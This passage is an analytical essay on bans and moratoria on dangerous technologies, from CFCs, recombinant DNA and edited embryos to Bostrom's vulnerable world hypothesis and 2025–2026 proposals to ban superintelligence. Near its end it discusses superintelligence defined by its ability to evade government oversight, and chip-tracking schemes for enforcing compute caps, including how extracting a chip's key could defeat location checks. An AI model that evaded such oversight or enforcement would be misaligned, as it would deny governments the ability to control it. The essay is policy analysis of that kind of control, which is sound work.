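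In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues used measurements from South Korea and Japan and models of the wind to trace 40% to 60% of the global increase to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. The Chinese government inspected foam makers and shut illegal plants. Two papers in *Nature* in 2021 found that by 2019 releases had dropped sharply, to near their earlier level, both in eastern China and worldwide. Nobody has established where the rest came from, because large parts of the world have no monitoring stations close enough to detect it.

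Detection and enforcement worked, but they took about six years. The delay did little lasting harm, because the ozone layer responds to the total gas that accumulates over decades. A similar delay in finding someone breeding a contagious pathogen could be fatal.

### Scientists who police themselves

Research moratoria usually begin with the researchers themselves. In July 1974, Paul Berg and ten colleagues set out the terms of the American microbiologists' pause in a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment with recombinant, or combined, DNA. One could have made bacteria resistant to antibiotics or able to produce toxins, and the other involved genes from viruses, some of which cause tumours in animals. No one is known to have broken this pause.

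The moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments lasted seven months. About 140 people then met at Asilomar and agreed on guidelines that matched the safeguards to the danger. Riskier experiments would need sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. A few experiments remained off limits. The US National Institutes of Health issued detailed rules in June 1976 and began relaxing them less than three years later, as the feared accidents did not happen. By 1982 patients could buy human insulin made in engineered bacteria.

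The pause was easier to keep than the rules that followed, because it was short and most people in the small field relied on the same few funders and journals. In 1977 researchers at the University of California in San Francisco, who were racing other teams to clone the insulin gene, used a DNA carrier that the authorities had not yet certified. They destroyed the material and repeated the work with an approved carrier, and the public learned of the breach months later from *Science*.

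The agreement on human genome editing was looser, and more people were able to break it. In December 2015 the organisers of an international summit declared that it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until researchers had resolved the safety questions and society broadly agreed. The statement had no legal force. Chinese guidelines from 2003 forbade such pregnancies but carried no criminal penalty.

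In November 2018 the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. He had tried to make them resistant to HIV, though doctors already had safer ways to prevent a father from passing on the virus. A third edited child was born in 2019. Several American scientists had known of his plans, and some had urged him to stop, but none alerted the public. He Jiankui revealed the breach himself, expecting praise. This weakens Joy's hope that colleagues would expose forbidden work.

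In December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui, who created the first gene-edited babies, to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally, and China has since made it a crime to implant an edited embryo. Françoise Baylis and colleagues surveyed the laws of 106 countries in 2020 and found that 75 prohibited pregnancies from edited embryos, five of them with exceptions, and that none explicitly permitted them. It is encouraging that no further births have come to light, but an edited child looks like any other, so a clinic could probably keep its work secret. Commercial interest is also growing. In 2025 the American company Preventive raised about $30 million to study whether embryo editing can be made safe.

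The most recent appeal concerns organisms that nobody can yet make. Many biological molecules could exist in two forms that mirror each other like a pair of hands, but life on Earth uses only one form of each. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that bacteria built from the opposite forms might escape the immune defences of people, animals and plants, and spread with few natural enemies. They asked researchers not to create such "mirror life", and funders not to pay for it, unless strong evidence showed it would be safe. One of the 38, the biologist Kate Adamala, had been working towards a mirror cell and gave up the project.

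Their appeal resembles fine-grained relinquishment, since it leaves people free to make individual mirror molecules, some of which could become long-lasting drugs. It is hard to decide how close to a living cell such work may come. As of October 2026, the appeal is still voluntary, no treaty has been written for mirror life, and no one has announced making a mirror cell. The Biological Weapons Convention would forbid making one as a weapon but not for peaceful research. The appeal's supporters thought a mirror bacterium was probably at least ten years away, so less than two years without one is almost no evidence of whether the restraint will last. But they acted at the early stage when, as Collingridge observed, changing course is still easy.

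### The technologies nobody built

Famous cases are a biased sample of attempts at restraint because failures attract more attention. A banned weapon used in a war makes headlines, while a machine that engineers sketched and then abandoned may be recorded only in an archive. If historians noticed nine out of ten failed attempts but only three out of ten successful ones, and their books described 18 failures and 12 successes, the true numbers would be 20 and 40. Restraint would have worked two-thirds of the time, even though most of the attempts in the books failed.

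Two collections are meant to correct the bias. Maas has gathered about 160 candidate cases of delay, restraint or abandonment, though he says many need much more analysis. His examples include radiological weapons, nuclear-powered aircraft and a bomb proposed by the physicist Edward Teller that would have been 670,000 times as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima. People who dismiss such cases tend to assume the technology could never have worked, but Maas argues that this is often wrong.

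Sometimes it is right, however. If half of the 40 successes in the example were machines that would have failed anyway, the success rate would fall from two-thirds to a half. One of Maas's examples is Project West Ford, an American plan to reflect radio signals off a belt of copper needles in orbit. The Air Force did put the needles up in 1963, and the signals got through, but communications satellites soon made the idea pointless. Maas also lists the shogunate's "firearms ban", which Japanese historians have rejected, and he attributes the decline of early electric cars to their unmanly image, although their batteries also gave them a short range.

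The other collection belongs to AI Impacts, a research group that Katja Grace co-founded. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) argued that people who fear a machine could destroy humanity should at least consider not building it. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for precedents. It counts a case only if someone could have expected to profit substantially from a technology and held back out of concern for harm to others. This excludes a government that abandons a weapon because it costs too much.

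As of October 2023, AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* contained only three cases that the group had investigated, along with a longer list of plausible ones. The first is geoengineering to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, which the group estimated could be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century. The second is nuclear power, which Italy banned and other countries regulated heavily. The third is the vaccine challenge trial, in which doctors deliberately infect volunteers to learn quickly whether a vaccine works.

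Korzekwa (2023), in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, concluded that social norms can be a powerful restraint, especially when regulators enforce them. A drug company that infected volunteers without permission might lose all its standing in medicine. Accidents and scandals, such as the Fukushima nuclear disaster, can strengthen these norms for decades. Restrictions also tend to reinforce themselves. Builders of nuclear plants had fewer chances to learn how to build them more cheaply, so the plants stayed expensive and fewer customers wanted them.

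Scientists have particular influence while a field is young, and they can use it to end a taboo as well as to uphold one. Few climate researchers wrote about geoengineering until 2006, when the Nobel laureate Paul Crutzen published an article on it. According to Korzekwa, the number of geoengineering papers then rose more than twentyfold. One respected dissenter was enough to end the taboo, much as the unilateralist's curse would predict.

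Korzekwa mainly doubts whether anyone was strongly tempted to use these technologies. Most of the benefit of a cooler planet, cleaner air or an earlier vaccine would have gone to the public, so a company that held back may have given up very little. He also thinks the public is gravely mistaken to support present nuclear safety rules. Norms can keep people from using a technology worth billions, whether or not it is dangerous.

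### Which features go with success

The table compares the six bans and moratoria on the features that seem most likely to matter. "Producers" are those able to make the technology, whether or not they tried.

| Case | Substitutes | Producers | Can outsiders see a breach? | Military or commercial value | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Nuclear and conventional weapons | Dozens of states | Rarely | Military, but unreliable | Vast Soviet breach; no wide spread |
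| Nuclear weapons | Protection by an ally | About 40 states | Usually, with inspections | Very high military value | Four new owners since 1970, one of which disarmed |
| CFCs | Good, though sometimes dearer | Few large firms, later some small plants | Yes, but slowly | Modest commercial value | Production down about 99%; one large known breach ended |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Other experiments | A small research community | Likely on publication | Little at first, later very high | No known breach in seven months |
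| Edited babies | Embryo screening, other treatments | Many laboratories and clinics | Rarely | Small but growing | Three known births |
| Mirror bacteria | Separate mirror molecules | None yet | Uncertain | Little so far | No known breach since 2024 |

The CFC ban has the best record of any long-term ban in the table, and nearly all the conditions favoured it. The ban on biological weapons had few capable rivals at first, but breaches were almost impossible to detect, and the Soviet Union exploited this for years. Nuclear weapons are the most surprising case, because governments value them enormously and yet few have them. This is probably because the materials are scarce, the factories are easy to spot, and powerful countries punish or protect those tempted to build the weapons. A ban can therefore hold despite strong temptation if breaches are easy to see and someone is willing to act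 on what the inspectors find.

Six cases are far too few to prove this. If a researcher compared six bans, each of which either held or failed, on four features unrelated to the outcome, and each feature was present or absent at random, there would be about a 63% chance that at least one feature would seem to predict success or failure correctly in five or more cases. The features also occur together. CFCs had both good substitutes and visible breaches, so we can't tell from their history which mattered more. And "held" means something different for a seven-month pause than for a fifty-year treaty.

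The cases also differ in how much failure people could tolerate. Korzekwa points out that the risks of most past technologies grew with the number of units built. Two nuclear power stations, for example, produce about twice as much waste as one. Illegal foam makers could release thousands of tonnes of CFC-11 and others would still have time to stop them. Korzekwa fears that a single powerful AI system might endanger the whole world, so even a ban as successful as the one on nuclear weapons would not be enough. The same would be true of a mirror bacterium that escaped and multiplied.

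## Could compulsion hold all technology at a fixed level?

Governments can refuse to sign a treaty or withdraw from it later. People who think a single failure could kill everyone may therefore want an authority that can compel obedience. Max More's Full Stop is the extreme case, in which that authority forbids new technology everywhere and punishes people who develop it.

### What the enforcers would have to control

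A singleton could enforce the freeze, or all the major powers could commit to enforcing it together. Under a joint agreement, each power would have to open its laboratories to rivals and help punish its own allies if they broke the freeze. A singleton would not need such an agreement, but somebody would first have to create it by conquest or consent.

The enforcers would need a definition of invention. Suppose they keep a register of permitted designs. A factory that changes its alloy because the usual ore has become less pure would depart from the register, as would a plumber who finds a new way to run a pipe around a beam. If the enforcers forbid such changes, some things will stop working, but if they allow them, small improvements will accumulate. They would also have to license some plant breeders and vaccine makers and watch them especially closely.

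Some materials and machines are easy to control because so few people make them. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, builds the machines that print the most advanced computer chips, so an authority that controlled ASML could greatly slow progress in computing. Too many companies make steel and electric motors for the authority to control them this way. Teaching is even harder to control, because a technician who understands why an engine overheats may also see how to build a better one. The authority could teach each technician only part of the work, but it would then risk losing the skill, as the United States lost the ability to make Fogbank, a material used in nuclear warheads.

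The freeze must also outlast its founders. If rulers change every 20 years on average, a freeze of 1,000 years has to survive 50 successions. If each new ruler has a 1% chance of abandoning it, the freeze has about a 61% chance of lasting 1,000 years and less than a 1% chance of lasting 10,000.

### Bostrom's urn

Bostrom makes the best-known argument for enforcement on this scale in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), although he does not want to stop technology. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, where most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. Nobody has yet drawn a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom attributes this to luck rather than wisdom, and points out that people can't un-invent a technology once they have drawn it.

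He illustrates the danger with the physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. Building a bomb turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very difficult to produce. He asks what would have happened if anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass. Szilard could not have persuaded many colleagues to keep quiet without telling them why. If the government had closed physics departments, the excluded students would have tried to guess the reason, and some would have guessed correctly. After the first cities were destroyed, governments might have confiscated glass and batteries and executed people who hid them.

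Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis says that continued technological development will at some point give people capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world moves far enough out of its "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade.

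The semi-anarchic default condition has three features. States cannot reliably stop individuals from doing things that almost everyone condemns. The world has no dependable way to make states cooperate when their vital interests conflict. And people and governments have many different motives, and a few people, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", are willing to destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

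Bostrom distinguishes four ways in which a technology could devastate such a world.

| Vulnerability | How the disaster happens | Bostrom's example | Main protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 0 | People who mean well overlook a hidden danger | A physics experiment that converts the Earth into "strange matter" | More caution before the first use |
| Type 1 | Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | The bomb made from glass, metal and a battery | Preventive policing in every country |
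| Type 2a | Powerful states gain by using a destructive technology | A nuclear first strike that leaves the enemy unable to retaliate | Global governance |
| Type 2b | Very many people each gain from a slightly harmful act | Global warming several times as severe as the real kind | Global governance, with ordinary law enforcement |

Scientists have made the kind of serious error that could leave a danger hidden. In 1954, American physicists expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to yield about 6 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not add to the explosion. Bostrom considers it lucky that scientists made this mistake and not one about whether the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere.

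He treats the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks we can't reasonably be confident that it is false. No run of harmless inventions could refute it, since the next one might be dangerous.

The hypothesis applies only if technological development continues, so a Full Stop would in principle avoid the danger. Bostrom calls general relinquishment "exceedingly unpromising". He counts scientific ideas and ways of organising people as technology, so a complete halt would require nearly everyone to stop inventing anything. He considers this unrealistic, and so harmful that it would itself be an existential catastrophe. The second objection depends on his view that permanent stagnation destroys most of humanity's potential. He does support giving up especially dangerous lines of work, such as using lasers to enrich uranium, which might make bombs much easier to build and nuclear power slightly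 cheaper.

### Watching everyone

Bostrom concludes that only much stronger policing and global governance could protect the world against most black balls. He describes an extreme form of this policing, the "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, whose cameras and microphones record continuously. Software interprets the recordings and sends anything suspicious to an officer, who can question the wearer or dispatch the police. The software blurs intimate body parts, and other monitors watch the officers for abuse.

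Bostrom calculates that monitoring everyone in the world would take less than 1% of world output if it cost about $140 per person per year, a price he suggests technology might reach. For the 7.7 billion people alive in 2019, the bill would have been nearly $1.1 trillion. That was about 1.2% of world output at market exchange rates, and less than 1% only after adjusting for lower prices in poorer countries. It was little more than half of what governments spent on their armed forces that year.

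Watching only researchers would be far cheaper. UNESCO counted almost nine million in 2018, so at Bostrom's price it would cost about $1.2 billion a year. Governments could pay 100 times as much per researcher and still spend less than 0.2% of world output. But this system would miss amateurs, and anyone planning forbidden work would have a reason to leave the profession first.

False alarms would be a larger problem than the price. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would cause mass destruction whatever the penalty. One in a million is 8,000 people in a world of eight billion. If the software flagged 99% of them but also 0.1% of everyone else, it would flag about 1,000 innocent people for every real plotter.

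A Full Stop would be harder to police than a ban on mass murder. Bostrom wants a system that can suppress what more than 99% of people strongly oppose, but most people don't object to improvements such as a better washing machine, so informers and juries would be reluctant to help. An officer watching a recording also often couldn't tell whether someone was repairing a machine or improving it.

A government able to enforce a Full Stop would have less reason to want one. Bostrom argues that policing and global governance together would make it safe to go on inventing, even if some inventions were black balls, because the police could stop anyone who tried to use them. The argument fails for hidden dangers, because the police would have no reason to interrupt an experiment that everybody thought safe. It also fails if the government itself is the danger. In both cases, only a halt to the research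 would reliably help.

Bostrom acknowledges that these powers could be terrible in the wrong hands. Surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and make everyone else more timid. A world government would be a single point of failure, since if a bad ideology took hold there, people might never get to try an alternative. Governments that built the system in advance but left it mostly unused would create what he calls "turnkey totalitarianism". Yet if they waited for a clear threat, they might have only days or hours to build a system that takes years. He suggests that several independent bodies could each have to approve any use of the data, but is unsure how well this would work.

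Bostrom reaches no overall verdict on whether the world should move in this direction. A commenter on the forum essay *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* says it exaggerates his recommendations and treats him as an advocate of measures he only analyses. The commenter was replying to a suggestion that very good vaccines or protective equipment could neutralise a biological black ball without mass surveillance, and agreed that many solutions are possible.

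### Why past dictatorships softened

The economist Bryan Caplan thinks the remedy could do more harm than the danger it is meant to prevent. In "The totalitarian threat", a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008), he asks why the most oppressive governments of the twentieth century did not last. He calls a government totalitarian if it tries to remake human nature, usually through an all-embracing ideology, a single party, police terror and control of the economy.

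Nazi Germany fell because it lost a war. Caplan thinks Hitler faced no serious internal threat and would probably have ruled for life if he had been less aggressive abroad. The Soviet Union and China became milder after their most brutal leaders died. Khrushchev released most of Stalin's slave labourers, and Deng Xiaoping turned China towards a market economy. Gorbachev later lost control of his moderate reforms, and the Soviet Union collapsed.

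Caplan argues that these systems ended because later leaders were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth to maintain them. Those leaders had seen that people in freer countries were richer and happier, and had lost faith in their own system. He rejects the idea that the systems ended because they did not work, since Stalin and Mao were most secure while millions of their people starved, and reform came when conditions were comparatively good.

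A totalitarian government could protect its future leaders from this disillusionment by cutting off contact with the outside world. But it would then miss foreign inventions and might fall so far behind that other countries could remove it at little risk to themselves. A world government would not face this dilemma, because its officials would have no better society to compare theirs with and no rival could overtake it. Caplan adds that stagnation might even help such a government, because it is easier for officials to follow the rule "Avoid all change" than to work out which changes would threaten them.

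A few totalitarian states that divided the world between them, as in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, would be almost as secure. Each would have to keep pace only with other stagnant societies, and the threat of war would help keep its people loyal.

This theory rests on very few cases. Caplan admits that the countries of the Soviet bloc collapsed together and so count as roughly one observation. North Korea is a partial counterexample, since the Kim family has kept power through two successions despite a far richer neighbour. But its technology has not stood still, and it built nuclear weapons to deter its enemies. Caplan also notes that ordinary authoritarian governments, which don't try to remake human nature, have lasted much better than totalitarian ones. An authoritarian government might be able to ban inventions without becoming totalitarian, although policing every workshop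 would push it towards totalitarian methods.

In a passage he later quoted on Econlib (2008), Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand years. In his chapter, he also estimates the chance at 0.1% if the number of independent countries does not decrease, and 25% if only one remains. He makes clear that these are guesses, but they show how strongly he associates the danger with political unification.

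### Would the freeze hold?

Bostrom's 2002 list of existential risks includes a "misguided world government" that stops technological progress. He lists a repressive global regime separately, because a tyranny might keep developing technology and use it badly. The physicist Max Tegmark described a narrower halt in *Life 3.0* (2017). In his "1984" scenario, a surveillance state run by humans permanently prevents superintelligence by banning certain kinds of AI research. Tegmark argues that only a global totalitarian state could enforce broad relinquishment, because any country that kept a transformative technology would eventually become rich and powerful enough to take over. The "1984" scenario is not a Full Stop, because the state could keep improving its cameras and medicines.

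The police would probably need better tools than the people they watched. A government that held its subjects at the technology of 1900 would still want computers and drones, and it would need chip factories and engineers to supply them. Technology would not be fixed if the police kept improving their tools, but if they stopped, smugglers would gradually learn the weaknesses of each camera and scanner without having to invent anything new.

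Knowledge would also survive the ban. A Full Stop that began today would leave millions of trained scientists and engineers, and anyone could take apart the machines in daily use to learn how they work. But advanced skills fade when nobody practises them. A century after the last advanced chip factory closed, a secret workshop might need decades to make a modern processor. So the freeze could become easier to enforce over time, if it lasted through its first few generations.

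Provinces and government departments would still gain by cheating, as the lord of Sendai did with his hidden gun works in Tokugawa Japan. If each of 50 provinces had an independent 0.1% chance per year of breaking the freeze beyond repair, the freeze would have less than a 1% chance of lasting a century. A competent central government might catch most cheats before they did lasting damage, but it would rely on information from local officials, some of whom would be cheating.

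The rulers would have reasons to make exceptions. A president with cancer would want better treatment, and a general facing a revolt would want better weapons. According to the historian Sima Qian, the first emperor of China ordered the burning of many books in 213 BC but spared those on medicine, divination and farming. The emperor also sent expeditions to find an elixir of immortality. A modern ruler with the same fear of death might run a secret institute to study ageing, and its staff would become the best biologists in the world.

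That research might also make the government more durable. Caplan considers any technology that helps solve the problem of succession very dangerous, and a ruler who did not age would rarely need a successor. A strict Full Stop would prevent the government from developing such a technology, so the freeze would be most secure if it began after the technology existed.

80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* describes large obstacles to lasting totalitarian rule. A regime would have to dominate much of the world, and then eliminate foreign competition, internal resistance, and political and social change. Under the survival formula for civilisation, a frozen world would also continue to face its existing hazards. Caplan points out that people in totalitarian states are afraid to report bad news, and that Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade. A farm official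 in a frozen world might similarly conceal a new wheat disease until the harvest failed. But such governments can deal forcefully with a danger they take seriously, as the Soviet Union did when it rapidly built an atomic bomb.

### Could the world manage with less force?

The astronomer Milan Ćirković thinks people can do a good deal before they resort to universal surveillance. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, he objects that Bostrom treats invention as if it were almost random. He wants researchers to look into Bostrom's urn of possible inventions, find the black balls, which are the dangerous technologies, and leave them there. This would require a map of how technologies relate to one another, like the mental map of a car's parts that lets a mechanic make a repair that looks hopeless to the driver.

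The map he has in mind would resemble the "technology tree" in a strategy game, which shows what players must discover before they can build each thing. Researchers could build the map from expert surveys, patent analysis and computer models, then estimate the risks on each branch. If it showed that a dangerous weapon depended on one rare instrument, governments could control the instrument and leave the rest of the field alone.

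Ćirković admits that critics may find the problem too complex, and replies that people have often wrongly declared a technology impossible. This reply is weak, because those mistakes also show how badly experts predict technology. A partial map could still be useful, since we can see that cheaper uranium enrichment would help bomb makers without predicting every invention. But a list of black balls and the steps leading to them could also help terrorists, so governments would have to keep part of the map secret.

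Ćirković's other proposal is to reduce the number of people who want to destroy civilisation. He suggests that totalitarianism radicalises a significant share of them. He calls this the "Ye Wenjie effect", after a scientist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. If he is right, harsh surveillance could create some of the enemies it is meant to catch, and their plots would then justify even harsher surveillance.

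A character in a novel is not evidence that this happens often. The founder of Aum Shinrikyo grew up in democratic Japan, and Ted Kaczynski in the United States. The effect would also have to be very strong to make surveillance counterproductive. If surveillance raised the share of plotters the police catch from 50% to 99%, it would have to increase the number of plotters more than 50-fold before more of them escaped.

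Bostrom had already doubted that changing people's motives would help much. Nobody knows how many willing attackers a disaster would require. Suppose that the number is equally likely to fall anywhere in a range covering *k* powers of ten. Halving the number of willing attackers then lowers the chance of disaster by

log₁₀2 / *k* ≈ 0.3 / *k*

This is 10 percentage points if the range covers three powers of ten and 5 if it covers six, which is close to Bostrom's estimate of 5% to 10%. Deradicalisation is therefore worth trying but cannot replace other protection. Ćirković agrees that deradicalisation would mainly buy time, and accepts that something like the Panopticon might be necessary if the world is unlucky enough.

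The sociologist James Hughes takes Joy's fears seriously, but he too wants to avoid a general ban. In *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats*, Hughes (2007) argues that moratoria on whole technologies "cannot and will not be implemented". He thinks the world instead needs stronger institutions, with international agencies to verify that countries obey common safety rules and sanctions strong enough to make them comply.

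One of his reasons is that poorer countries would not accept being denied new technologies. In the talks on strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention, developing countries insisted that any new arrangement should help them acquire biotechnology for peaceful purposes. More of them would accept a global freeze that stopped only new inventions, since they could still catch up by using existing ones. But it would end hope of a vaccine for any tropical disease that still lacked one. A freeze that held each country at its present level would make poorer countries' poverty permanent, and the rich countries would have to enforce it against most of humanity.

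Hughes concedes that his own proposal faces the same political obstacles. The United States and the Soviet Union refused to let inspectors work without restrictions, and United Nations members have shown little interest in creating a force that could uphold world law. But his agencies would have an easier task than the enforcers of a Full Stop, because countries would receive useful technology in return for obeying.

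### The cure and the disease

Defenders of world government have a serious argument that began with nuclear weapons. In a 1945 speech quoted in the forum entry *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, Bertrand Russell warned that making war rare was not enough, and that "great and serious war has got to be abolished". The historian Michael Bess argues that climate change, nuclear weapons, pandemics and artificial intelligence threaten the whole planet, and that only planetary institutions can manage them. By Bostrom's estimate, the world spent well over $10 trillion on nuclear arms during the Cold War because the two sides could not agree to do without them.

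Caplan quotes Robert Wright, who asks whether people would rather lose "sovereignty over your freezer, or sovereignty over your life". If inspectors only ever looked in freezers for anthrax, most people would probably accept the inspections. Caplan calls this best-case thinking, because the same inspectors might one day work for a tyrant. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan case against world government* adds that people harmed by a world government could not escape by moving to another country.

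A rough comparison brings out what the two sides disagree about. Let *c* be the amount by which a world government would reduce the chance of catastrophe, and *t* the amount by which it would increase the chance of a lasting tyranny. If *w* is how bad the tyranny would be compared with the catastrophe, the government is worth having only when

*c* > *w* × *t*

On Caplan's conditional estimates, *t* is about 25 percentage points. For someone who thinks a thousand years of tyranny is half as bad as extinction, a world government passes the test only if it reduces the chance of extinction by more than 12.5 points. Ord put the total existential risk over the next century at about 17%, so the government would have to remove about three-quarters of it. But Caplan's figures cover a much longer period. If Ord's risk recurred in each of ten centuries, the total would be 84%, and the government could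 pass by removing a small part of it. Ord does not expect the risk to stay that high for that long, and both men's figures are informed guesses.

The comparison also leaves out less drastic forms of enforcement. An international agency could inspect every uranium plant and every company that makes DNA to order, while countries kept their own governments and people remained free to compare them and move between them. That would preserve most of the pressures that Caplan thinks wore down totalitarian states. The agency could enforce fine-grained relinquishment wherever the dangerous work needed unusual equipment or materials, but not a Full Stop, because people can invent things in almost any workshop.

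## Could the development of superintelligence be stopped?

Training the most capable AI systems takes thousands of specialised chips, in buildings that can use as much electricity as a town. Campaigners therefore think an international agency could prevent superintelligence by inspecting the equipment, much as inspectors have helped slow the spread of nuclear weapons. They are asking for a fine-grained relinquishment, since most other work on AI would continue, but no legislature is considering a larger one.

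### Who is asking for a ban

The campaign began in March 2023, when more than 1,000 researchers and executives signed a letter asking AI companies to stop training the most powerful systems for at least six months (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*). No leading company did so. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, the charity that had organised the letter, published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that the work could proceed safely and the public strongly supported it. These conditions make the prohibition a moratorium, although it might never end. The signatories ranged from Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, to Susan Rice, who had advised Barack Obama.

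The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill in the British Parliament on 8 September 2026. The campaign group ControlAI had drafted it with a parliamentary lawyer, according to the group's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. The draft *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* would make it a crime to develop, deploy or operate superintelligence. Individuals could go to prison for life, and companies could lose a tenth of their worldwide turnover. The courts would normally have to destroy the offending models, and the government would have to seek a worldwide ban.

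More than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support Sobel's bill (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The government refused, but it was exploring narrower measures (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*). Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* gave 13 November as the date of the second reading, when MPs debate a bill's principles, and predicted little further progress. On 18 November, Davies (2026, *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*) described a forthcoming debate as the first of its kind, so MPs had probably not debated Sobel's bill.

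In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill on 23 September that would permanently ban superintelligence and pause other advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* proposes up to 20 years in prison for violators and the "corporate death penalty", which usually means dissolving a company. According to Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, the pause would cover systems trained with more than 10^25 operations. That threshold is about half of what the research group Epoch AI estimates OpenAI used for GPT-4 in 2022.

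Landes reported in November that the Senate and House versions were both in committee, and that Democrats had won control of both chambers. Both bills will lapse if they have not passed when the present Congress ends in January 2027, and their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them. Trump could also veto any bill that passed. He told the United Nations in September that "we will only encourage superintelligence", as quoted in Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*.

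The most detailed plan for a treaty is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in November 2025. MIRI is a Californian non-profit that has warned about superintelligence for two decades. Scher and colleagues want the United States and China to lead a coalition that limits both the size of training runs and research that could make small runs dangerous. They acknowledge that the political will for this does not yet exist.

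| Proposal | Limit on training compute | Limit on research | Intended end | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 statement | None specified | None specified | Scientific consensus and public support | Public appeal |
| UK bill, in ControlAI's draft | No figure; suppliers must report who uses their chips | Bans automated AI research | None | No government support |
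| Sanders–Casar bill | 10^25 operations during the pause | Bans AI that can develop new AI | None for the ban; safety rules for the pause | In committee when Landes reported in November |
| MIRI draft treaty | 10^24 operations | Bans work that brings superintelligence closer or helps people evade inspection | When development can proceed safely | Researchers' draft |

### A ban or a slower pace

The heads of the leading AI companies have asked for milder measures. *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published by Dario Amodei of Anthropic in September 2026, called for independent evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the speed of progress, and cooperation between governments. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed. A second essay by Amodei in November proposed laws on testing, auditing and managing the pace, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as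 Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*.

Burnham's position is closer to theirs than to Sobel's. On 30 November he called for a "Manchester Compact" among the countries of the G20, which Britain will chair in 2027. The four guardrails in 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* cover human control, openness about risks, independent checks and public benefit, but do not include a ban.

In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, Andrea Miotti, who runs ControlAI, objects that pacing "would do nothing to mitigate the extinction threat". This is right if the last step is equally dangerous whenever people take it, but not if researchers use the extra time to learn how to control these systems. The weakness of pacing is that it depends on this research succeeding, and if the research fails, someone still has to decide to stop.

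### Deciding what to forbid

Superintelligence is hard to define in law. The British draft describes it by its effects, as an AI system that can seriously damage national security because it can neutralise or evade the government, armed forces, intelligence services and police. Waiting until a system met that description would be unsafe, so the draft also restricts four "precursor skills": hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money and developing dangerous technology.

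Anyone who deliberately and materially improved one of these skills would commit an offence, whatever benefit they intended. This could affect useful work. For example, banks pay security firms to break into their networks and report the weaknesses. A company that trained an AI system to do this by itself would probably be improving the system's ability to hack.

Sanders and Casar's summary covers systems that match or exceed human abilities across "a broad range" of tasks. The announcement reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency* covers only systems that exceed them across "most domains". A prosecutor could argue that some existing systems meet the first definition, but would find it much harder to prove that they meet the second. Another ControlAI proposal, the *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, uses a third definition, based on whether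 a system can escape human oversight and upset international stability. As Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) notes, even artificial intelligence has no agreed definition.

The MIRI draft largely avoids this problem by limiting training compute, the number of calculations used to build a model. An inspector can count those calculations before anyone knows what the model can do, so the limit can be enforced without proving that the model is dangerous. But the number is only a rough guide to danger. A cap of 10^24 calculations would forbid a large weather-prediction model, unless the rules exempted it, and allow a smaller model that is unusually good at hacking.

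### Finding the chips

A cap on compute is enforceable only if governments know who has the chips. New chips are fairly easy to trace because so few companies supply them. Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them using printing machines it depends on ASML for, and three firms make nearly all the fast memory they need. Governments could require these companies to record every chip and its buyer. The British draft would make large suppliers of computing power keep a register of their customers, how much each one uses and for what purpose.

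A trusted computer can also help to locate a chip by sending it a coded message and timing the reply. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the reply arrives within ten milliseconds, the round trip is at most 3,000 kilometres, so the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Several such computers in different places can narrow down its position, provided nobody has extracted the chip's secret key and installed it elsewhere.

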